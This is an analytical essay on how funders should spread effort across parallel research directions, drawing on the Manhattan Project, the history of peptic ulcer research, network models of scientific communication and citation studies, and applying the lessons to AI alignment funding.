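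Funders seldom have to choose between running every project at once and running them one at a time. Scherer gives an example in which each project has a 5 percent chance of success and the funder wants a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds within six rounds. The cheapest plan is to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 projects in successive rounds, stopping at the first success. The funder starts with a few because the later ones may be unnecessary. In another set of calculations, with a 1 percent chance of success per trial, spreading the trials over two rounds was much more profitable than running them all at once, but a third or fourth round added little.

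Researchers also have more reason to run projects in sequence if finishing one makes the next more likely to succeed, and more reason to run them in parallel if teams can learn from each other along the way.

### Adding up the chances

If n independent directions each have a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, because they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten directions with a 5 percent chance each give 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. This is less than the sum of their chances, 50 percent, because sometimes more than one succeeds and the extra successes don't count. For the same reason, an eleventh direction adds only 3 percentage points, although its own chance is 5 percent. In the probability model in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, some duplication is worthwhile because it makes success more likely, but competing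 companies can end up with too much.

These figures are lower if the directions can all fail for the same reason. Suppose all ten rest on one assumption that has a 50 percent chance of being true, and each has a 10 percent chance of success if the assumption is true. Each direction still has a 5 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is only 0.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 33 percent. More generally, if the assumption is true with probability q and each of n directions has an overall chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is q × [1 − (1 − p/q)ⁿ], which can never exceed q.

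A funder can raise that limit by dividing the directions between two unrelated assumptions, each with an even chance of being true:

| Directions, each with a 5 percent chance | All independent | All share one assumption | Half on each of two assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 37% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 55% |
| 60 | 95% | 50% | 73% |
| Limit | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The differences are modest with ten directions, but with sixty the assumptions matter more than the number of directions. That is a reason to ask what today's alignment directions have in common before adding more.

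The Manhattan Project's two materials came close to the last column, because the main doubts about them were different. Scientists knew a good deal about uranium-235 but struggled to separate it, whereas plutonium was easy to separate but they knew almost nothing about it. However, the project's leaders expected the gun design to work for both materials. When it failed for plutonium, half the project depended on the implosion group alone. Every route also rested on a more basic assumption, that a bomb small enough to carry would explode at all. If that had been false, a sixth or seventh way of making the material would not have helped.

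### Teams that are too small

The formula assumes that each new direction brings its own researchers. Splitting a fixed staff among more directions does harm once the teams become too small to work.

Suppose a field has 60 researchers, and each research direction has a 5 percent chance of success if at least six people work on it and no chance otherwise. Adding people beyond six doesn't improve the odds. If the directions are independent, five teams of twelve have a 23 percent chance of at least one success, and ten teams of six have a 40 percent chance. Splitting the field into twelve teams of five would add two more directions but leave no chance of success, because every team would be too small.

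A real team could probably still make progress after losing one person. If a team of five has a 2 percent chance of success, twelve such teams have a 22 percent chance that at least one succeeds, which is still much worse than ten teams of six. The twelve teams do better only if each has a chance of at least 4.2 percent, which means that losing a sixth of its staff reduces a team's chance by about a sixth or less.

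Usually nobody knows the minimum team size. If it is equally likely to be four or eight, fifteen teams of four have a 27 percent chance of at least one success. Seven teams of eight, with four people left over, have a 30 percent chance. In this example, it is slightly better to risk making the teams too large than too small.

Ellerman, in *Parallel Experimentation*, describes a similar balance in animal breeding. Breeders divide a herd into smaller groups that can develop differently, then spread the best results to the others. But if a group is too small, inbreeding ruins it. Ellerman generally favours parallel experiments when nobody knows which approach is best, but he accepts the case for concentrating scarce resources on a few attempts when that gives people better control over them. Oppenheimer concentrated resources in a similar way in July 1944, when he had a limited number of scientists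 and one urgent problem.

### Where alignment differs

The bomb's designers agreed on the basic physics. *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory's wartime years, says scientists already understood the theory of nuclear weapons in outline when the laboratory opened in 1943, but were still very unsure about the details. When Groves asked scientists in Chicago in October 1942 how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need, they told him they might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. But they agreed on what to measure and how to measure it, whereas alignment researchers often do not.

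The agreement on physics also meant that the rival routes were all attempts at the same task. Economists who studied parallel development in the 1960s defined it as following several approaches when success with any one would suffice. That definition fits the uranium routes, since any plant that delivered enough uranium-235 would have been enough, but it does not fit alignment directions that address different problems.

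Success was also easy to recognise. Engineers could measure how enriched the uranium was, whichever plant it came from, and could test the implosion bomb by setting it off. They did not test the uranium bomb this way, because the physicists were confident that it would work, according to *Work on the Manhattan Project, Subsequent Events, and Little Known Facts* (2009), a participant's memoir. Alignment researchers can test only today's systems, so their results are less conclusive.

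If the tests are unreliable, more directions also produce more false successes. Suppose again that ten independent directions each have a 5 percent chance of producing a method that works. Every method that works passes the test, but so do 10 percent of those that don't. The chance that at least one method works is still 40 percent, but the chance that at least one bad method passes is about 63 percent. Only about a third of passing methods work, so a field that adopted the first method to pass would usually adopt a bad one. Adding directions does not change that share. For alignment, a better test could therefore help more than several new directions.

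The Manhattan Project was also short of time rather than money. Groves's rule was to build both methods if one was good and another was promising. Because copper was scarce, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to make coils for Y-12's magnets. Skilled people and materials were harder to find, and in June 1942 the project's leaders warned that the programme would take both from other war work. Still, each main route got a large staff and major industrial companies to build its plants. An alignment funder who starts ten directions can't count on finding enough experienced researchers for all of them.

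Finally, Groves and Oppenheimer could see all the routes and had the authority to move people between them. Lenfle considers strong central management indispensable to this kind of project. Alignment researchers work for companies, universities, charities and governments that compete for staff and funding, so if one direction fails as clearly as the plutonium gun did, nobody can move its researchers to the most promising alternative within two weeks.

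## Stomach ulcers: a consensus reached too early

A field with nobody in charge can abandon a good research direction without anyone deciding to. Medical researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause peptic ulcers (sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine). Microscopists had seen bacteria in stomach ulcers by 1875, but in the 1950s nearly all researchers blamed acid, stress or a mixture of causes. Two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, revived the idea in the early 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

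The usual explanation for the delay is a 1954 study by Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist. He reported finding no bacteria living in stomach tissue from 1,180 people and concluded that earlier researchers had seen contamination. His dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, show tissue structure well but this kind of bacterium poorly. Warren and Marshall used a silver stain, which shows the bacterium clearly, as Šešelja and Straßer explain in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*.

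A few people carried on after Palmer. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not get his results published and the authorities fined him. By 1978 gastroenterologists were reporting that acid-reducing drugs eased ulcers without curing them, since symptoms returned when patients stopped treatment. In 1979 Warren saw spiral bacteria in a stomach sample. Colleagues who trusted Palmer's result doubted him and Marshall at first, and Marshall became so frustrated that he drank a solution of the bacteria and fell ill. Opinion changed after other researchers repeated Warren and Marshall's work.

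### Had researchers already given up?

The field seems to have largely abandoned the bacterial explanation before Palmer published anything, although this story makes Palmer's paper the turning point. Historians had never checked how many people were working on bacteria before that paper appeared. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched a medical database for English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953 and analysed 162 of them. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those just included bacteria in a list. The letters "acid" appeared in 145.

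Radomski and colleagues suggest several reasons. Early in the century, two researchers had blamed particular bacteria, but others could not reproduce their results. One of the two, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection began in the teeth or tonsils and advised surgeons to remove the infected parts, which turned out to be dangerous and impractical. From 1943, surgeons treated ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, which seemed to work. Ulcers also became very common among soldiers during the Second World War, which drew attention to stress.

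The search covers only one language and one database, and it begins in 1943, so it can't show when the decline started. Citation records from the period are also too sparse to show how many people relied on Palmer. Still, four papers out of 162 is very few, which would be hard to explain if the bacterial theory had been a serious rival until 1954.

The correction matters because philosophers have used the case to argue that scientists can share results too widely. In their account, so many researchers read Palmer's mistaken study that the whole field gave up at once. Radomski and colleagues doubt that this is plausible, since a widely read paper also reaches more people who could notice its mistakes. Šešelja and Straßer think too little information reached researchers in this case. In 1940 two American doctors, Freedberg and Barron, had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and pointed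 out that the choice of stain mattered. Palmer cited their paper, yet nobody seems to have objected to his choice of stain.

Either way, researchers left a correct, testable explanation almost untested for decades. That supports maintaining a second research direction, but it is much weaker evidence that the field needed less communication.

### Doctors choosing between two drugs

The philosopher Kevin Zollman made the ulcer case well known in his field by using it to illustrate a model of communication among scientists. He published two versions, in 2007 and 2010. The simpler one, which Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) describe in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, works like this:

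1. Doctors choose between an old drug, which everyone knows works half the time, and a new one. The new drug's success rate is really 0.5 + ε, but the doctors know only that it is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε.
2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better.
3. In each round every doctor treats n patients, always with the drug that she currently thinks better.
4. She sees her own results and those of the doctors she has links to, and revises her confidence by Bayes' rule.
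5. The rounds continue until every doctor has gone back to the old drug or every doctor is almost certain that the new one is better.

A doctor updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the new drug works for s of n patients, she multiplies her odds that it is better by [(0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε)] raised to the power 2s − n. Results with the old drug don't change these odds, because its success rate is already known.

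Suppose ε is 0.1, so the new drug works 60 percent of the time. Four of the ten doctors are 60 percent confident that it is better, and each of them gives it to ten patients. In the first round it works for three, four, five and seven of their patients, or 19 out of 40. The expected number was 24, and the probability of a result this bad or worse is about 7 percent.

If all ten doctors see all the results, each multiplies her odds by 1.5 to the power −2, or 0.44. The four doctors' confidence falls from 60 to 40 percent, so they go back to the old drug. The other six already doubted the new drug and now doubt it more. Nobody will ever try the new drug again, so no later result can correct the mistake.

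Now suppose the doctors sit in a ring, each seeing only her own results and her two neighbours', and none of the four sit next to each other. The two with the worst results give up. The one with five successes has learned nothing either way and continues. The one with seven becomes 88 percent confident. If a neighbour started at 40 percent and has seen no other results for the new drug, her confidence rises to 77 percent and she starts using it too. The evidence is the same as before, but testing continues because the doctors haven't all seen the same part of it.

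Zollman compared groups connected in a ring, in a complete network, where everyone is linked to everyone else, and in a wheel, which is a ring plus one person in the middle linked to all the others. Groups in a ring chose the better option most often and groups in a complete network least often. He also ran every possible network of six people and found the same tendency. But fewer links made agreement slower. According to Weisberg, groups of ten reached agreement about five times faster in a complete network than in a ring.

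### Stubborn scientists

In the 2010 version, the scientists know neither success rate. Each starts with, in effect, an imaginary record of α successes and β failures for each method, estimates the success rate as α/(α + β), and then adds real results to the record. This means a lone scientist can get stuck too. If she expects method A to work 25 percent of the time and method B 75 percent, and B does work 75 percent of the time, she will probably use B forever, even if A works 80 percent of the time.

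A larger imaginary record makes a scientist more stubborn. Someone who starts with an imaginary record of four successes and four failures, then sees eight successes in 12 real trials, raises her estimate from 50 to 60 percent (12 out of 20). Someone who starts with 44 of each raises it only to 52 percent. Stubborn scientists who favour the better method keep testing it through a run of bad luck, so the field gathers more evidence before scientists settle on a method.

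When Zollman made his scientists very stubborn, the complete network became the most reliable of the three. They needed a lot of evidence to change their minds, and the complete network gave them the most. In the ring, they often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. A field can protect itself with stubbornness or with sparse communication, but combining them is worse than using either alone. Zollman concluded that a field needs diversity, but only temporarily.

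Disagreements are probably harder to end in reality than in the model. The model's scientists agree completely on what counts as a success, and they never start a separate journal or train students in their own method. The ulcer researchers eventually agreed, partly because antibiotics cured patients that other treatments had not cured.

### When fewer links help

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that sparse communication helps only when the problem is hard. Zollman had set the two options' success rates at 0.5 and 0.501 or similarly close values. With ten scientists each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the better option's rate was 0.51 and disappeared at 0.525. It also shrank as the group grew or as each scientist collected more data per round. In all these cases the scientists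 had enough evidence to find the better option anyway, so having fewer links only delayed them.

The delay can be very long. With 100 scientists and rates of 0.5 and 0.501, the complete network chose correctly in 99.12 percent of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring chose correctly in every run but took 1,977 rounds. If a round took a month, the ring would take about 165 years to avoid the complete network's error rate of less than 1 percent.

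In this model, the advantage is also largest where a mistake matters least. A doctor who settles on a drug with a success rate of 0.5 instead of 0.501 loses one successful treatment in a thousand. Options that are easy to confuse have nearly the same value here because the results doctors observe are also the results they care about. But in alignment, two methods could perform almost equally well in tests on today's systems and very differently on more capable ones. A wrong choice would then be easy to make and have serious consequences.

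Rosenstock and colleagues do not think the model matches real research closely enough for anyone to say which fields have the problem. They also find it odd to respond to a shortage of good evidence by hiding some of it. They suggest instead having scientists who keep exploring, or demanding more data before a field accepts or rejects a theory. Either approach would let everyone use all the evidence.

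Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman later modeled the effect of exploration. In each round, each of eight scientists usually takes the option with the better record but tries the other with probability ε (a different ε from the one above). The ring still did better than the complete network when ε was 0.05, but the complete network did better when ε was 0.35. Even at 0.05, the chance that at least one of the eight tries the neglected option in a given round is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent, so a run of bad luck can't permanently end testing of that option.

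But as in Thoma's simulations, each scientist would rather leave the exploring to someone else, because everyone learns as much from her result as she does.

Experiments with people give the idea some support. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) reviews several in which volunteers looked for good solutions to a problem and could see what some of the others had found. Groups with less information sometimes did better, because their members tried a wider range of solutions. Zollman now says that diversity has little value in easy problems, and that several ways of preserving it have serious drawbacks, including slower agreement and sometimes lasting division into camps.

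### How many people should work on the less promising method

In Zollman's model, nobody decides how many scientists should work on each option. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens treated that as the main question. Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) opens with the fall of the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Kitcher imagined that one day in 1787 an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier moved the evidence from slightly in favour of phlogiston to 51 percent against. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, they would all have switched as soon as they heard the result. That would be a bad way to divide chemists between theories when the evidence is so nearly balanced.

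Both philosophers gave each method a success function, which is the method's probability of success for any number of people working on it. Each extra person usually raises that probability by less than the one before. The next person can therefore add more by joining a method that is less likely to succeed, if few people are working on it.

Suppose that at most one of two methods can work. There is a 60 percent chance that it is the first and a 30 percent chance that it is the second. If a method can work, each person who joins halves the remaining chance that the group will miss the solution. With n workers the first method succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) and the second with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ). The two can't both succeed, so the chances add up. This is what six scientists can achieve, along with each one's chance of getting the credit if all the credit goes to one person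 and everyone on the successful method is equally likely to be that person:

| Workers on the first and second methods | Chance that either succeeds | Chance of credit for each worker on the first | Chance of credit for each worker on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 59% | 9.8% | – |
| 5 and 1 | 73% | 11.6% | 15.0% |
| 4 and 2 | 79% | 14.1% | 11.3% |
| 3 and 3 | 79% | 17.5% | 8.8% |
| 2 and 4 | 73% | 22.5% | 7.0% |

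If all six choose the method more likely to be right, the field succeeds 59 percent of the time. Moving two of them to the other method raises this to 79 percent. The fifth and sixth people on the first method add less than 3 percentage points between them, while the first two on the second method add 22.5.

The field is more likely to succeed here if scientists only want credit than if they only want to work on whatever is most likely to be true. When all six are on the first method, one of them can raise her chance of credit from 9.8 to 15 percent by switching to the second. A second scientist has no reason to follow, because her chance would fall from 11.6 to 11.3 percent. With five scientists on the first method and one on the second, the field has a 73 percent chance of success, which is most of the possible gain. If each newcomer's reward were instead proportional to how much she added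 to the field's chance of success, newcomers' choices would raise that chance to 79 percent.

Credit in science works roughly like this, with the first person to make a discovery getting nearly all of it. According to Weisberg, Strevens argued that scientific communities adopted this custom because it spreads people across projects. The example makes that seem plausible, though a custom can have a useful effect without having arisen because of it.

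Weisberg points out that the models also require every scientist to know the success functions and what all the others are working on. If the six each notice that nobody is on the second method and all switch to it at the same time, the field's chance of success falls to 30 percent. A summary of Weisberg's research, also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, reports that the models behaved very differently when he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions. They concluded that the models don't show that giving credit to the first discoverer produces the best division of labour.

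Ordinary disagreement can spread scientists across methods, just as credit can. If two of the six scientists believe the second method is better, the field gets its 79 percent without special incentives. Kuhn thought science depends on reasonable people weighing the same evidence differently, for much this reason. Alignment researchers already disagree plenty in this way, so the field may have less need than ulcer research did for incentives to spread people out.

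A field may need only a few people on the less promising method. In a field of 20 with the same success functions, the chance of success is 60 percent if everyone works on the first method. Moving four people to the second raises it to 88 percent, and no division gives more than 90 percent. This assumes that four people are enough to make progress.

### Which remedies are practical

Reducing communication seems the least practical way to keep a second option under study. Scientists want to publish, and a funder who tried to slow them down would need to know in advance that the problem was hard enough to justify the delay. Temporary isolation is easier to defend. The four teams that made images of a black hole with the Event Horizon Telescope worked separately, with different methods, before comparing their results. When the images were similar, the teams had more reason to trust them, since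 no team could have copied another's mistake. But all four were working on the same task, so their isolation helped check one result but didn't preserve rival theories.

A funder also can't reasonably ask scientists to be stubborn. Some will be anyway, and their colleagues can tolerate some stubbornness, but it may continue long after the evidence has settled the question. Outsiders can also exploit it, as tobacco companies did when they paid for research on other causes of lung disease to prolong doubts about smoking.

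Funders have more control over exploration. They can give most of their money to the leading direction and reserve a smaller share for others, which deals with the problem that individual scientists gain little from exploring. When reviewers disagree about which proposals are promising, a funder can reject the clearly bad ones and choose among the rest by lottery, with better odds for those the reviewers prefer. Reviewers tend to like safe and familiar work, so a lottery funds some proposals they would have turned down.

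A laboratory with expensive equipment can't switch methods every year, so such a funder may do better to give long grants to a few laboratories that stay with an unpopular direction than to ask everyone to explore now and then. Those laboratories will probably make fewer discoveries, and their staff may find it harder to get jobs. It seems fair to compensate them for that risk, and without compensation good people may refuse to take it.

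Medicine has a further limit, because doctors should not give patients a treatment they believe is worse just so the field can learn from it. Researchers can run a trial when experts disagree about which treatment is better, and a funder can then support doctors on both sides. Once hardly any experts believe in a treatment, a trial of it is no longer justified, even if their doubt rests on an early mistake. Laboratory work does not have this limit. In the 1950s, somebody could have stained more stomach samples with silver at little cost and no risk to patients.

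Sharing results more widely could also help. Companies pay for most research in the United States and often keep the results private while reading everyone else's. In simulations, this can give company scientists an advantage, because they learn from a wider range of tests than the people who publish. Requiring companies to share their results after a fixed period would let others learn from those tests too, and still leave companies a reason to do the research. Researchers can also pay more attention to people whose work their field tends to overlook, as ulcer researchers overlooked Lykoudis. His new direction already had promising results but lacked a group of researchers willing to check them.

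## Large scientific fields: more papers and less attention for each new idea

Scientists now have far more papers to read than the doctors who overlooked Lykoudis did. Each new research direction adds more, and people have to read them before the direction can influence anyone. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examines how attention changes as fields publish more. It covers about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, with 1.8 billion citations, in a database that divides research into 241 subjects. Chu and Evans measured a field's size by the number of papers it published in a year, and attention by the citations that new papers gave to older ones in the same subject.

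In electrical and electronic engineering, the largest subject, citations shifted towards papers that already had many:

| Papers published in the year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The same papers also stay at the top for longer in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared each subject's list of its 50 most-cited papers with the next year's list, using a correlation that equals 1 if the order stays the same. The correlation was about 0.25 for subjects with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for subjects with 100,000. In the largest fields, the top 1 percent of papers received as many citations each year as the year before. Citations to papers just below them fell by about 17 percent a year, a rate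 that halves them in under four years.

A new paper is less likely to become one of the 0.1 percent most cited in its field if many others come out in the same year. Chu and Evans estimate that papers from 1980 that reached this level typically took nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year, and less than one year in a field with 100,000. An idea that needs several years to gain readers apparently has little chance of becoming widely known in a large field.

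They also used a disruption score, which measures whether later papers cite a paper without also citing the earlier work in its reference list. Let *a* be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only the references. The score is (a − b)/(a + b + c). If a is 60, b is 20 and c is 120, the score is 40/200, or 0.2. A positive score means that more later papers cite the paper without its references than with them.

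The share of disruptive papers falls steeply as fields grow, but the number still rises. The last column multiplies Chu and Evans's shares by the size of the field:

| Papers published in the year | Share with a positive score | Share with a very high score | Number with a very high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

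A field a hundred times larger therefore produces only about seven times as many highly disruptive papers. These papers are also harder for readers to find, because they make up one in 167 papers instead of one in 11.

### Overloaded readers

Chu and Evans think that reviewers and readers with too many papers judge each one by which well-known paper it resembles, rather than on its merits. An idea that resembles none of them is then less likely to get published, read or cited. Researchers notice this and present their work as an extension of something famous, or avoid unusual ideas, so most new papers add citations to papers that are already highly cited.

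New ideas may also keep each other from spreading. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. If grains fall slowly and the pile settles after each one, a single grain can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile. If they fall quickly, many small avalanches interrupt each other and none gets far. Similarly, an idea that spreads from reader to reader may not get far before the next ones arrive.

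Some of the evidence for overload comes from authors who stayed in electrical engineering while it grew. Chu and Evans report in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that when the field was ten times larger, the same author's citations were about 2 percentage points more likely to go to papers in the top 1 percent. So experienced researchers also changed their citation habits, but only slightly.

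### What the correlations leave open

Chu and Evans say they cannot rule out other causes. Fields usually grow as they get older, and a field that has found a good set of central papers may attract more people because of it, in which case the stable list would cause the growth. When they compared each subject only with itself and controlled for the passage of time, a tenfold increase in size raised the correlation between successive top-50 lists by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Two tenfold increases would add 0.18, but the simple comparison above shows a difference of 0.49, so most of that difference seems to come from something other than size.

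Citations are also an imperfect measure of which ideas dominate a field. The most-cited paper in molecular biology every year since 1982 describes a way to measure small amounts of protein. Researchers cite it because they use the method, and Chu and Evans agree that molecular biology has kept advancing since then.

The highest disruption scores may fall just because of how they are calculated. In a larger field, more papers cite any given earlier work, so *c* grows and moves the score towards zero, even if readers treat the new paper exactly as before. The share of positive scores avoids this problem because it depends only on whether *a* is larger than *b*.

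New work that people can easily check may be an exception to this pattern. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the study, gives the examples of deep learning and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Both spread quickly through large fields because a small laboratory could try them and see that they worked. New theories can rarely be checked this way, and neither can most ideas about aligning systems that don't exist yet.

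### After a leading scientist dies

Nobody can assign sizes to fields at random, but the deaths of prominent scientists come closer to an experiment. Max Planck thought a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this idea on biomedical research in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* From a list of 12,935 elite life scientists, they selected the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

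To define a subfield, they took a paper that one of these stars had published as head of a laboratory and collected the papers with the most similar titles, abstracts and keywords. They then compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive. The two groups had been publishing at similar rates before the deaths, so the deaths probably caused any later differences.

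After a star died, the star's former co-authors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield than expected, and everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Co-authors had written only about 11 of every 100 papers, so these changes amount to roughly two fewer papers from them and nearly eight more from other people. The increase among non-collaborators was largest for the most-cited papers, with about 38 percent more in the top 1 percent by citations and no clear change in the least-cited quarter.

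Most of the extra papers came from people who had previously done little or no work in the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. The star's established competitors contributed little to the increase. This suggests that a funder looking for new directions should recruit outside the field as well as among its dissenters.

The stars do not seem to have kept people out deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the government panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders preferred not to challenge someone so prominent. Non-collaborators published 13 percent more after the death of a star with above-average citations, but only about 4 percent more after the death of a less-cited one. Former co-authors may have done more to keep outsiders out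 of some subfields, since outsiders entered less where more of the co-authors sat on grant panels. That comparison is less certain, because panel membership, unlike a death, may be linked to other differences between subfields.

This is better evidence of cause and effect than Chu and Evans could get from citations. But the newcomers did not publish more in total, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues therefore don't claim that science as a whole gained.

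### When competition attracts too many teams

Extra teams take up attention and also cost money, and in several economic models competition can attract too many of them. Suppose a discovery is worth $100 million, and each team costs $4 million and has an independent 10 percent chance of making it. If n teams are already looking, one more raises the chance of a discovery by 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ. The ninth team adds about $4.3 million in expected value, but a tenth would add only $3.9 million, less than its cost, so nine teams are best. Together they have a 61 percent chance of success, and the expected value exceeds their total cost by $25 million.

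If the first team to succeed receives the whole $100 million, however, teams will keep entering until there are 22. Each newcomer considers its own chance of winning, part of which it takes from the other teams. The chance of a discovery rises to 90 percent, but the expected value exceeds the cost by only $2 million. Each team may be doing a sensible amount of work, or even too little. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* contains a model in which the industry as a whole does too much research even though each company does less than would be best for society.

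The example gives the opposite result if the winner receives only part of the value. With a reward of $50 million, five teams enter, four too few. Alignment is probably more like this, since most of the benefit of a safe AI system would go to people who did not pay for the research.

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) showed that competing teams may also choose projects that are too similar, although it did not treat parallel research as wasteful in itself. Society gains only from the best result, but each scientist wants to be the one who gets it. Suppose two teams use the same method, which has a 50 percent chance of working. They succeed or fail together, so each has a 25 percent chance of coming first. An unrelated method has a 30 percent chance of working. If one team switches to it, the chance that somebody succeeds rises from 50 to 65 percent.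 But the team that switches would have only a 22.5 percent chance of coming first, so neither team switches.

Neither team would have a reason to try the unrelated method unless its chance of success was more than one in three. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, reach a related conclusion about the choice of problems. In their model, competition leads researchers to put too many resources into the problems with the highest return and to tackle good problems too soon.

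Adding teams can increase both variety and duplication. In the model in *The road not taken*, having more companies never reduces either one, while more intense competition among them increases variety and reduces duplication. Secrecy makes duplication worse, and *The Role Of Information In Innovation And Competition* describes how companies that hide their dead ends cause others to repeat them. A company has an incentive to hide its dead ends because it gains when rivals waste time on them. Alignment researchers at competing companies have some of the same incentives, but a funder of outside research can require its grantees to publish failures.

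### Races to publish a protein's structure

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and they often race each other to publish the same one. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tests whether these races lower the quality of research. Scientists deposit their structures in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each one on objective measures such as how fine a detail the data can show. The paper also estimates how important each structure looked before work on it began, by predicting its citations from what scientists knew at the time.

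Protein structures at the 90th percentile of this importance ranking were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished the more important structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins might just be harder to study. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures and who cared less about publishing first. In these groups, quality fell less as importance rose, as one would expect if racing was the cause. They also surveyed 309 structural biologists about an imagined project. Those told that a competitor was very likely said they would take 11 months to finish it, compared with 17 months for those told that a competitor was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks.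 More than 8,000 researchers in several sciences answered the same questions, and most fields showed a similar pattern.

Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, but an improved version took 3.1 years on average to appear. The second team usually had to start again with new crystals, at about $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimated the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, depending on the cost per structure and which repeats they counted.

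Scientists overestimate the harm of losing a race to publish. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein identified 1,611 races in which both teams had finished before either published. The losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the winner, or about 44 percent of the two papers' total. Structural biologists expected it to receive 59 percent fewer. They also thought that a team about to publish had a 27 percent chance of losing a race, but the actual figure was about 3 percent. Some of the rush to publish may therefore come from overestimating these risks, and better information would be an easy way to reduce it.

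Losing a race can push a team towards something new if it still has time to change its project. The few teams in this position took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost at the last moment, and they tended to add more structures and to study the protein's function as well as its shape.

### Repetition as a check

One argument for duplication is that a second team catches the first team's mistakes. Dasgupta and Maskin make an exception for this in a footnote, calling independent confirmation "a different matter altogether". If two independent teams each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 20 percent of the time, they agree in 68 percent of cases and are wrong in only about 6 percent of those.

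The benefit disappears if both teams rely on the same misleading test. Repetition is also more useful after the first result is out, because the second team can choose a result that matters and try a different method. Two teams that race in secret provide some check on each other, but both have reason to hurry, and neither can look for weaknesses in work it hasn't seen.

Repeating important results seems a good use of money in alignment, where independent checks are uncommon. But replication serves a different purpose from starting new directions, and a programme that funds only novel work will probably get few replications.

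### Many small grants or a few large ones

Studies of grant size mostly favour spreading money more widely. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) found that Canadian researchers in three disciplines had less impact per dollar when they held larger grants, and that those whose funding increased did not reliably achieve more. *Concentration or Dispersal of Research Funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2020) reviewed about 20 years of such research and found many studies in which returns levelled off or diminished as grants grew.

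Grants can also be too small. Suppose each project must spend $100,000 before it produces anything, and its output is the square root of the remaining money in thousands of dollars. A single grant of $1 million produces √900, or 30 units. Five grants of $200,000 produce 5 × √100, or 50 units, and ten grants of $100,000 produce nothing. Under these assumptions, the best grant size is always twice the starting cost. A theorist may need little more than a salary, while someone who trains large models needs far more, so one grant size is unlikely to suit both.

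Most of these studies also measure output by papers and citations. If Chu and Evans are right about overloaded readers, some of the extra papers from small grants will make it harder for other work to get attention. A funder can offset this by asking each team for one thorough result instead of several quick ones. Chu and Evans similarly suggest that universities reward researchers for writing fewer, deeper papers.

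### A small field beside a very large one

Alignment is much smaller than electrical engineering and has no settled set of central papers. Chu and Evans mention that researchers in small, new fields may explore various lines of inquiry until they agree on a fruitful one. The pair's findings on large fields are therefore a weak reason to limit the number of directions in alignment now.

However, alignment researchers share conferences, reviewers and readers with the rest of AI, which is one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data. A new idea in alignment competes for attention with all of that work, and with papers that language models helped to write. In a small field, the number of experienced people who can judge an unfamiliar idea also matters more than the number of papers. If twenty such people can each follow five new directions closely, a hundred directions can have one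 careful reader each, or fifty can have two. A funder that starts more directions than this should probably pay for readers as well.

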